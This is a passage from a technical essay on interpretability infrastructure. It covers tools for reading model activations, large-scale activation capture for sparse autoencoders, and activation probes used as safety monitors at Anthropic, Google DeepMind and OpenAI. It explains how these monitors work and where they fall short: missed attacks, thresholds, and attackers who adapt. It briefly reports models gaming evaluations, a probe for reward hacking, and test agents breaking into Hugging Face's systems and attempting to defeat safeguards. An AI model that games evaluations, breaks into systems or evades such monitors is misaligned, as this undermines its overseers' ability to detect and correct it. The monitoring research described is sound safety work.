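However, a company's public tools don't reliably show what tools it has internally. In June 2024 OpenAI published results from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4's activations, so its researchers must have had some way to extract those activations.

### Open libraries

One co-author of the Garçon article, Neel Nanda, later left Anthropic and tried to do independent research. He found plenty of good open software for training and using models but very little for examining their internals, so he wrote TransformerLens in 2022. Its core features borrow heavily from Garçon's interface. The library worked with open models that resembled GPT-2, and an early description stresses how much a researcher can do with a small model in a notebook. It did not address models spread over several machines.

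Supporting many models was laborious even on one machine. TransformerLens used its own implementation of the transformer, and someone had to translate each new type of model into it. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this the library's biggest problem. Support for new models lagged behind the field, and any difference from the original code could introduce a bug. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, leaves the original code in place and adds hooks through an adapter. It supported 48 model architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. At release it could not yet split a model across devices as the old version had, but newer documentation (TransformerLens, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*) lists a setting for using several GPUs.

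NNsight, from a group based mainly at Northeastern University, was the closest public equivalent to Garçon. The researcher describes an experiment in ordinary PyTorch notation, and NNsight turns it into a graph, which lists the operations and where each one connects to the model. A service called NDIF then runs the graph on a model that it keeps loaded. Because NDIF receives a graph instead of arbitrary code, many people can safely share one copy of the model. By 2024 NDIF could host Llama 3.1 405B, then the leading open-weight model. NDIF needed a grant from the US National Science Foundation and machines at a national computing centre, which suggests how much infrastructure Garçon's 1,000 lines of code relied on.

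NNsight cannot access the internals of models such as GPT-4 or Claude, whose owners keep the weights secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer this access without revealing the weights, and encourage them to do so.

Some of these limits persisted into 2026. In April, *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) observed that existing tools still supported models spread across several GPUs less well than models on a single GPU. The UK AI Security Institute built *vLLM-Lens* after finding that other tools could not run the largest open models or were prohibitively slow. Running the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on four machines, it applied three lie detectors to 371 samples in under four and a half minutes. The tool could read and alter only the residual stream, and a Garçon-style interface was still in development.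 In August, *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) announced a tool with 34 standard hook points that runs at close to the speed of an ordinary inference server.

Anthropic released its own library in May 2025, for a method called circuit tracing. The user enters a prompt and gets an attribution graph, which partly shows the steps the model took to reach its output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* says that participants in its fellowship programme developed the library for open-weight models, and gives examples from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. By 2026, circuit-tracer's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* listed models up to Gemma 3 27B. Someone first has to train a set of transcoders for each model, which are networks that imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using a few interpretable features at a time. Anthropic had applied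 the method to Claude internally, but outsiders could not use the library to do the same.

| Tool | Date | Models it opened | Did it reach the developer's largest models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope | April 2020 | Eight or nine vision models, later CLIP | No |
| Garçon | December 2021 | Anthropic's own models | Yes, by design |
| TransformerLens | 2022 | Open-weight models, at first like GPT-2 | Only where the weights were public |
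| Transformer Debugger | March 2024 | Small language models, such as GPT-2 small | No |
| NNsight with NDIF | July 2024 | Open-weight models up to Llama 3.1 405B | Only where the weights were public |
| Circuit-tracing library | May 2025 | Open-weight models, at first 1 to 2 billion parameters | No |

### Did the early tool lead to the later research?

Anthropic had a tool for inspecting its largest models within its first year, and it later published a great deal of interpretability research. By 2024 it had extracted more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. This sequence does not by itself show that the early tool led to the later research.

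But Anthropic's founders wanted to do this research before they had the tool. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that the founders decided to make interpretability central to the company, and that in 2021 they developed the mathematical foundations and software infrastructure for it. One of them, Chris Olah, had started the field of mechanistic interpretability and had contributed to Microscope at OpenAI. In a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had kept an interpretability team throughout, although the work had no commercial value for about the first four years. A company this committed to interpretability would probably have published a lot of research even with worse tools.

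Amodei's history also describes an obstacle that Garçon could not remove. The team concluded that most neurons in language models mix many unrelated concepts, which held up progress for a while. Sparse autoencoders offered a way around this, and researchers outside Anthropic, who did not have Garçon, discovered the same approach in parallel. Anthropic's first major results with sparse autoencoders, in 2023, came from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, which would fit easily in a notebook.

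There is better evidence that tools affect how quickly people work. OpenAI called Microscope's fast feedback "essential" to discovering some unexpected features in vision models, such as neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Nanda's move is also informative, because Nanda kept the same research interest but had worse tools. Nanda was frustrated enough to stop and build a replacement, TransformerLens, and its page now lists eight pieces of research that involved it. This is only one person's experience, and some of that research would surely have happened anyway.

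Tools also affect which models people can study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%, although much better open models were available. The researchers suggest that engineering barriers may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that small models are good enough for many questions. In Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic points out that many papers use open models that don't need a large cluster, and that some run on a laptop.

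Research limited to small models can miss behavior that appears in larger ones. *vLLM-Lens* cites work by Read and colleagues, who found signs that GLM-5 was gaming its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 was aware of being evaluated, but did not find the same signs in smaller models.

A better test would compare companies that were equally interested in interpretability but built their tools at different times. OpenAI and Anthropic do not fit, because Olah and others interested in interpretability left OpenAI for Anthropic. The evidence suggests to me that Garçon sped up Anthropic's research and let it study large models sooner, but that the founders' commitment to interpretability explains more of the total output.

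Any company that was training models across many machines in 2021 already had most of what Garçon needed. If such a company had no comparable tool, the work of writing one is unlikely to have been the main reason.

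## Saving activations from very large models

Garçon returned only the numbers a researcher asked for, which works well for testing one idea at a time. Other methods require copying and storing activations, called activation capture, for millions or billions of tokens. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders are the main users of these stored activations.

### Why sparse autoencoders need so much data

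Given an activation vector $x$, the encoder of a sparse autoencoder calculates how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the vector:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$, written $w_i$ below, is the direction that one feature stands for. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce

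$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|w_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The language model's weights do not change, and the model does not have to be running as long as its activations are on disk.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the residual stream at the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. This took less compute than using the feed-forward neurons, because the residual stream has fewer dimensions. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for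 at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature in the largest autoencoder responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues used each activation only once, so more steps also meant capturing more activations. In their trials, as the compute budget increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

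About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million live features out of 34 million. In the smallest autoencoder, only 2% were dead. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features, but an autoencoder also needs examples to learn from. If a concept comes up once in 10 million tokens, 3 billion tokens contain about 300 examples of it, and 50 million contain about five.

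Developers differ on how much data is enough. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can produce a useful autoencoder for a smaller model, and that a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. But *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) used at least 4 billion tokens for every autoencoder, including those for a model with only about 2 billion parameters. The amount needed depends on the size of the model, how many features the researchers want, and how rare those features are.

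### Why fast inference servers obstruct capture

A simple script that runs a large model at 100 tokens per second would take 347 days to process three billion tokens. An inference server is far faster, but several of the techniques that speed it up also make its activations harder to copy.

One is continuous batching. The server receives requests at different times and puts together a new batch for every forward pass (one run through all the layers). If three requests contribute 5, 3 and 4 tokens, the server joins them into one table of 12 rows, with a mask that stops the tokens of one request from attending to those of another. A hook at the end of a layer receives the 12 rows without labels. *OrigaMI* (2026) explains that the same batch can mix tokens from prompts with tokens that the model is generating for other users. Khatri notes that to use the activations, a developer has to work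 out which request and token position each row came from.

Servers also cut long prompts into chunks so that no single pass takes too much memory. The activations from one document then arrive in several captures, and each capture may also contain pieces of other documents.

Goodfire used tensor parallelism to split Kimi K2 Thinking among eight GPUs. A hook that copies activations before the GPUs combine their work saves eight partial results. If the hook runs on every GPU after that step, it saves eight identical copies.

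The last technique is the CUDA graph, a recording of the operations in a forward pass. Normally the CPU starts each GPU operation individually, which takes time. With a CUDA graph, the server can record the sequence once and have the GPU replay it, using the same memory addresses and table sizes every time. A hook is usually ordinary code that runs on the CPU, so it does not run during a replay, and activations are copied only if the developer built the copying into the recording. Even then, copying activations for only some requests is awkward, because the graph repeats the same operations on every pass.

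The servers' usual extension points did not help with saving activations, since they give access only to the final logits. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which describes a plug-in from March of that year, says that vLLM did not support reading or changing a model's internal states.

vLLM has since gained a capture feature of its own, which reuses a path built to speed up text generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM already had code to pass these along. As vLLM's developers describe it, the new feature adds a dummy draft model that makes no guesses. It puts the activations it receives into its cache, and a connector saves the cache to disk.

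This spares researchers from patching the server by hand, but it saves only some of the data they might want. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, which promotes a rival tool, the feature saves token IDs and the activations from selected layers, while the rival offers more kinds of internal data. The example command in vLLM's *extract hidden states* also stops the server from splitting prompts into chunks.

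### Goodfire's pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire published its method in February 2026. The company had already trained autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* mentions a custom inference engine for that model. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the company instead modified SGLang, which it judged would need smaller changes than vLLM.

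Two decisions kept the changes small. Goodfire copied the residual stream just after each GPU had received the combined output of the feed-forward block, so each copy was complete and Goodfire didn't need code to assemble it from parts. It also ran only finished text through the model, so it could leave out CUDA graphs, which help mainly when a server generates tokens one at a time.

The remaining problem was speed. If the model had to wait while each batch of activations travelled from the GPU to a disk, the server would lose most of its advantage. Goodfire therefore divided the work into stages that run at the same time:

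1. During the forward pass, the server copies the activations into a buffer on the same GPU. This is quick because the data never leaves the GPU's memory, and the server has reserved the space in advance.
2. The server adds a small record to a queue in the CPU's memory. The record holds a reference to the copy, information about which tokens are in the batch, and a signal that shows when the copy is complete. The model can now carry on with its next calculation.
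3. A background thread takes the record, waits for the signal, and moves the activations to CPU memory. It uses a reserved area that the GPU can write to directly.
4. Another thread splits the batch into its original documents, labels the activations with their document and token positions, compresses them and writes them to disk.

The labelling requires some arithmetic. If a document's chunk starts at token $c$ of the document and its first row in the batch is row $s$, then row $r$ holds the activations for token

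$$p = c + (r - s)$$

If the server cuts a 10,000-token document into chunks of 4,096 tokens, the third chunk starts at token 8,192 (counting from zero). If that chunk begins at row 300 of its batch, row 800 belongs to token 8,692. The code also has to interpret SGLang's records correctly, because a field such as the sequence length means different things when the server is reading a prompt and when it is generating text. A mistake would be hard to notice, since the file would still contain real activations but match them to the wrong tokens.

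Goodfire reports that each machine of eight GPUs processes 14,000 tokens per second while capturing activations. At that rate, ten machines finish 3 billion tokens in about six hours. Goodfire says that a more naive approach on the same hardware would take closer to a week. That works out to roughly 500 tokens per second per machine, so Goodfire's system is almost 30 times as fast. Goodfire gives no speed for the same server with capture switched off, so readers cannot tell how much the copying slows it down.

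Goodfire trained an autoencoder on the stored activations, then extended the same server code to turn features up or down while the model was reasoning.

### How much storage the activations take

The size of an activation store, before compression, is

$$\text{bytes} = \text{tokens} \times \text{layers saved} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The width is the number of entries in the residual stream. *Kimi K2* gives it as 7,168 and the number of layers as 61, and Kimi K2 Thinking shares this design. For 3 billion tokens, one layer and a 16-bit format, which takes 2 bytes per number:

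$$(3 \times 10^9) \times 1 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 \approx 4.3 \times 10^{13} \text{ bytes}$$

That is 43 terabytes. Goodfire's store took about 33 terabytes after compression, 23% less, if it used a 16-bit format.

Saving the residual stream after all 61 layers would take about 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). In 60 of the layers, Kimi K2's router sends each token to 8 of 384 experts, each with 2,048 neurons. Saving the neuron activations of the chosen experts would add 5.9 petabytes.

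The disks also have to keep up with the model over a whole run, although Goodfire's buffers can absorb short delays. One layer produces 14,336 bytes per token, so a machine that processes 14,000 tokens per second has to save about 200 megabytes per second before compression. For 61 layers, the figure is about 12 gigabytes per second.

The formula does not include the number of parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026), the model card for a later Moonshot model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2, but the same width. Saving one layer's activations would therefore take the same 43 terabytes, and saving all 93 layers would take about 4 petabytes.

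A new model may require more work on the capture code than on the disks. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, says that Kimi K3 carries a collection of attention outputs through all its layers. SGLang's standard layer code assumed otherwise, so the developers had to write special code paths for the model. A hook that copies one residual stream at the end of each layer could miss some information that later layers use.

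### Gemma Scope: saving almost every layer

Google DeepMind has saved far more data than Goodfire, from much smaller models. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders on the open Gemma 2 models. They covered the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream at every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions, but only a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. The project took more than a fifth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

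Gemma Scope also saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. A pebibyte is $2^{50}$ bytes, about 13% more than a petabyte. The total was this large partly because each number took 4 bytes, twice as many as in the Kimi example. Gemma 2 9B has a width of 3,584, so 8 billion tokens from one point in one layer take up about 115 terabytes, which agrees with Lieberum and colleagues' figure of about 100 tebibytes.

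Reading the data back was also a serious problem, because an autoencoder is a small network and gets through its training data quickly. In one example, eight of Google's TPU chips processed a batch of 4,096 vectors in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, the disks had to supply about 1.3 gigabytes per second of Gemma 2 9B activations for a single autoencoder, and the team often trained several on the same activations. The team therefore set up shared servers that read each piece of data once and passed it to all the training jobs that needed it. A job that fell behind could collect the batches it had missed when the server went through the data again.

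The order of the data matters too, because neighbouring tokens in a document tend to have related activations. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled the vectors in groups of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not have been much better, but did not test this. According to Strad's summary of a discussion among Anthropic researchers, shuffling slowed their work more and more as the data reached petabytes, until the team stopped to redesign the process.

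The second Gemma Scope was about five times as large as the first. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, and its autoencoders and related networks have more than 1 trillion parameters in total. These networks cover every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind used an internal tool called Mishax to access the models' activations.

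Some of the new networks read several layers together, because a feature can be spread across layers in a way that separate autoencoders miss. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in the technical paper that the input grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the compute and parameters needed by a simple implementation grow with the square of that number, so covering four times as many layers takes 16 times as much of both. More efficient code made the growth in compute roughly proportional to the number of layers. Even so, the team trained one type of all-layer network for only the two smallest models.

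For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from public datasets, had the models write responses, and adapted the existing autoencoders to these conversations. This is close to Goodfire's approach of producing the text first and collecting the activations afterwards.

| Project | Model | Points captured | Tokens | Data stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion parameters | Three per layer in the two smaller models | 4 to 16 billion per autoencoder | About 22.5 petabytes |
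| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Several per layer in all five models | Not given in the announcement | About 110 petabytes |
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion parameters | One layer | 3 billion | About 33 terabytes |

The layers a developer chooses to save, and the number format, can affect the size of an activation store far more than the size of the model does. Goodfire's model had about 37 times as many parameters as the largest Gemma model, but its store was less than a thousandth the size of Gemma Scope 2's.

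### Saving, sampling or recomputing

A developer who has run a model on some text can save all the activations, save a sample of them, or keep only the weights and the text and rerun the model when someone needs the activations.

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them, and they expected this to hold in general. The comparison depends heavily on prices. Goodfire's run used about 476 GPU-hours, which would cost about $950 at an illustrative $2 per hour. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 33 terabytes costs $22 a day. Ten days of storage then costs $220, a little under a quarter of the price of a new run, and 100 days costs $2,200, more than twice the price of a new run. Google owns its data centres and may pay much less for storage than an outside customer.

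The number of times researchers will use the data matters at least as much. If one run costs $R$, storage costs $S$ per day, and the researchers need the activations $k$ times over $t$ days, saving is cheaper when

$$S\,t < (k-1)\,R$$

At the illustrative prices, keeping Goodfire's data for up to about 170 days would be worthwhile if the data were used five times. Google DeepMind released more than 2,000 autoencoders in the first Gemma Scope, counting variants, and wanted to be able to retrain them at any time with different settings. Lieberum and colleagues say that regenerating the activations would be better if disk space or reading speed were limited, or if the team knew all the settings in advance and did not need to return to the data.

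A sample can also work well for research on autoencoders, which depends more on a wide variety of tokens than on any particular one. A sample is much less useful for investigating an incident. If a developer saves the activations from a random 1% of conversations and a fault affects 50 conversations, the chance that none of those 50 were saved is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. The developer could save the activations from every conversation that a monitor flags, but this would miss faults that the monitor was not designed to detect.

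Keeping the weights and text takes far less space than saving activations, and lets the developer capture them from any layer later. At 4 bytes per token, 3 billion tokens of text need 12 gigabytes, and Kimi K2's weights need about 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter.

| Records kept for 3 billion tokens of Kimi K2 Thinking | Approximate size | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at all 61 layers | 2.6 petabytes | Activations inside the layers |
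| Residual stream at one layer | 43 terabytes | Every other layer |
| All layers for 1% of conversations | 26 terabytes | Most examples of a rare event |
| Weights and tokens only | 2 terabytes | The exact numbers from the original run |

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) recomputed activations to study when a reasoning model decides to use a tool. The researchers generated the reasoning with vLLM at normal speed, then ran the finished text through the model again with hooks. From that one pass, they took the activations at several positions, including the start and end of the reasoning and points 5% and 10% of the way through.

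Capturing activations during generation can be much slower. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that saving activations while open-weight models wrote their answers slowed generation substantially. The project took several weeks to months and produced about 3 terabytes, less than a tenth of what Goodfire saved overnight. The comparison is rough because the project studied several model families and used three H100 GPUs and some smaller ones, while Goodfire used 80 GPUs. Generation can be faster than this. Desai and colleagues built a system that captures activations while a model split among several GPUs writes its text, and converts them into vocabulary scores afterward.

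A second run can still show the small rounding differences that Khatri measured. They are hard to avoid on a live server because the batch size varies with demand, as the company Thinking Machines Lab explains in a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Thinking Machines published replacement code whose results do not depend on batch size, but a developer would need to use such code in both runs. The differences could be larger in a model like Kimi K2, because a rounding difference can change which expert the router chooses when two have almost equal scores for a token.

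Recomputing is less reliable when the original run was abnormal. If a failing GPU corrupted some of the activations, a healthy GPU would not repeat the error, and the new activations would look normal. The same could happen if the original server had a bug that the developer has since fixed, or used a less precise number format. If someone was steering the model's features at the time, as Goodfire's server allows, the developer would need a record of every adjustment to repeat the run.

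A developer can check for such problems by saving a few of the original activations. Saving one vector from one layer for every 1,000 tokens would take only 43 gigabytes for the 3 billion tokens in the Kimi example. The developer can then run the text again and compare the new activations with the saved ones. Differences well above the usual rounding error would be a sign that something other than the text and the weights affected the original run.

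## Detectors that read activations while a model runs

Activation classifiers, small detectors of the kind Google DeepMind uses in Gemini, score activations while the model is still running. Once the server has the score, it can overwrite the activations as usual. Storing activations to analyse later cannot stop a harmful response, because the user has the answer long before anyone analyses the files.

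### Training a classifier

The developer starts with examples of text that do and do not show the behaviour, and labels them 1 and 0. It runs them through the language model and uses a hook to copy the activations at one layer, often near the middle. The simplest classifier, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum for each token and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

$$s_t = w \cdot x_t + b$$

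$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_t}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector for token $t$, $w$ holds one weight for each of its entries, and $b$ is a constant. A sum of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the error between the score $p$ and the label $y$:

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

The language model's weights do not change. If the classifier's score passes a threshold, the system acts, for example by refusing the request or sending it for a more careful check.

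A developer can also find the detector's weights without training, by subtracting the average activations for the harmless examples from the average for the harmful ones. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that this method, applied to simple synthetic code examples, found a direction in the activations that accompanies reward hacking. Either way, the weights fit one model's activations, so the developer has to produce new weights for each new model, although it can reuse the labelled text.

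A further complication is that the labels usually describe whole conversations, while the classifier scores single tokens. A conversation labelled harmful may begin innocently, and training that pushed every token's score towards the label would make the classifier suspicious of innocent openings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's solution. In training, they average the sums over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot decide the outcome, and give most weight to the places where the average is highest. While the model is writing, the server keeps a running average instead:

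$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly old tokens lose influence. The server needs to store only one number per conversation from one token to the next.

### The arithmetic per token

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the $d$ activations at one layer, which takes about $2d$ operations, a multiplication and an addition for each activation. A model's forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Kimi K2 has a width of 7,168 and 32 billion active parameters, so a linear probe at one layer would take 14,336 operations per token and the model would take about 64 billion, roughly 4.5 million times as many.

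Anthropic's probe reads every layer because its accuracy fell when it read fewer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe would still need only about 377,000 operations per token on a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096. Even a small separate language model, with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion operations to read the same token. The probe needs so little computation because it reuses activations the main model has already computed.

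A probe avoids most of the storage problems that Goodfire and Google DeepMind faced, because if the GPU computes the weighted sum, only one number per token has to leave it. The developer still has to put a hook into a fast inference server and match each row of a batch to the right conversation, so most of the work of adding a probe is engineering and getting labelled data.

### Raw activations, features or a direct question

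Instead of using a classifier, a developer could ask a language model whether a passage is harmful. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared this approach at OpenAI with several kinds of classifier. They used activations from an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and tested three kinds of task: finding harassment or violence in passages labelled by experts, telling whether the model had answered factual questions correctly, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

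| Method | Extra computation while the model runs | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model about the passage | Another run over the passage | A reasonable baseline that needs no labelled examples |
| Classify raw activations | Almost none | Less accurate than using features |
| Classify sparse-autoencoder features | Small | The best choice when extra computation is limited |
| Ask the model, then classify its activations | Another run over the passage | The best choice when extra computation is available |

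With enough labelled examples, classifiers could do much better than the model's direct answer. Asking the question and then reading the activations worked well with fewer examples, and it better handled test passages that differed from the training ones, for instance in language.

Asking the question takes a lot of computation, though, because the model has to process the passage again. Tillman and Mossing reduced the computation by putting the question after the passage, so that the model could process the passage once and reuse the result for every question. For example, if a developer checks a 1,000-token passage for ten kinds of behaviour, using a 50-token question for each, ten separate runs would process 10,500 tokens. Processing the passage only once reduces the total to 1,500.

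Most of the work behind the classifiers on features went into training the sparse autoencoder beforehand. The autoencoder had about 512,000 features, and its first stage of training used 136 billion tokens, about 45 times as many as Goodfire captured from Kimi K2 Thinking. The classifier then needed only about 1,000 of those features, taking the highest value of each one anywhere in the passage. Other researchers have found little or no benefit from features unless they also take the highest values, so part of the advantage may come from how the method combines tokens. The tests were also fairly small; the one for harassment had 522 passages, 149 of them positive.

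### Staged monitoring and its cost

A classifier that uses little compute will raise many false alarms when the behaviour it detects is rare. The classifier that Google DeepMind chose for its main experiments recognised about 91% of short requests for help with a cyberattack, and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were such a request, the classifier would flag about 77 harmless prompts for every real one it found. Refusing every flagged prompt would annoy users, and a popular service would have too many for people to review.

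Staged monitoring gives the flagged cases a second opinion. The classifier reads everything and passes a fraction $f$ to a slower, more accurate monitor, usually a language model. If the classifier costs $c_1$ per conversation and the language model costs $c_2$, the average cost per conversation is

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + f \times c_2$$

Suppose a company has a million conversations to check. The classifier costs a ten-thousandth of a cent per conversation and passes 5% of them on to the language model, which costs one cent per conversation. The total is \$1 for the classifier and \$500 for the language model, compared with \$10,000 for sending every conversation to the language model. Reducing the share passed on from 5% to 4% would save \$100, while making the classifier free would save only \$1.

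But the usual way to reduce that share is to raise the classifier's threshold, which also makes it miss more harmful conversations. The language model can't catch those, because it receives only the conversations that the classifier flags. If the classifier flags 95% of harmful conversations and the language model detects 90% of those, the whole system catches 85.5%.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

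Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The version Anthropic described in 2025 used language models to check prompts and responses separately. It added 23% to the cost of running Claude and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues published its successor in January 2026, after testing several designs.

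They began by replacing the separate checks with an exchange classifier, a single language model that reads each response together with the prompt. This was more robust but cost 50% more. They then put a smaller language model in front of it, at about a third of the cost of the larger one. The smaller model read everything and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the larger model costs 1 unit, the formula gives

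$$0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$$

so the smaller model accounted for about 77% of the bill. In the final design, a linear probe on Claude's own activations took its place and passed on 5.5%:

$$0.00 + 0.055 \times 1 = 0.055$$

This is about an eighth of the compute used earlier, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the reduction came from no longer running a language model on everything.

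| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompts and responses | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

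The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its language model is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task, and the decision on a flagged conversation combines both opinions:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe remains useful at this point because it tends to make different mistakes from the language model. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get harmful answers, the two together did better than either alone or two language models together.

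Anthropic ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe passed on 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. More than 99% of the probe's alarms were therefore false or too weak to justify a refusal, so the probe could not have decided refusals by itself.

The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better protection. Anthropic counted a vulnerability as high-risk if an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. But if the system were only as robust as the pair of language models, they would have had roughly an even chance of finding one or none in the same amount of testing.

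Anthropic's table compares how much compute the systems use but doesn't give that as a share of the compute needed to run Claude. If the older design added about 23%, as the 2025 version did, the new one would add about 0.8%.

### Google DeepMind's classifiers for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built classifiers for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to classify because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The classifiers read only the user's prompt, whereas Anthropic's also monitor the response.

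Long prompts caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and a linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt can miss a short harmful request because the rest of the text dilutes the average. A probe that relies on the highest-scoring tokens can instead flag harmless prompts, since a very long text has many chances to produce a high score by accident. One design of this kind flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

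Training on long prompts helped but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers instead changed how the classifier combines its scores. They trained their selected design only on short prompts. It passes the activations through a small neural network, takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
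|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 11.4% |
| Selected classifier | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 14.1% |

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of three error rates. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Choosing these weights is as much a judgement about how to treat users as a technical decision. A developer more worried about attacks would choose a lower threshold and accept more interruptions.

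The selected classifier costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model. Google DeepMind used two thresholds for the staged version. The system clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and asks a language model about the rest. In Anthropic's design, even the highest-scoring conversations get a second check.

Passing roughly 8% of prompts from the classifier to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a staged system can beat Flash at about a fiftieth (2%) of its cost. The two figures probably describe different settings, since sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about 8% as much as sending all of them, if the prompts were of average length. The uncertainty ranges for most settings overlap, so the exact ranking of the systems matters less than the large difference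 in price.

All these error rates come from test datasets, and the classifiers in Gemini may do better or worse on live traffic. The researchers also say their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind designed these systems to catch harmful requests from users. OpenAI's newest system looks for misbehaviour by the models themselves during internal training and testing. OpenAI announced it on 18 August 2026, the month after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on frontier models used internally and on their reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

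According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), activation classifiers now run on every token that a monitored model generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation at each stage. The investigators examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. For models at least as capable as one it calls Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For the stronger Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

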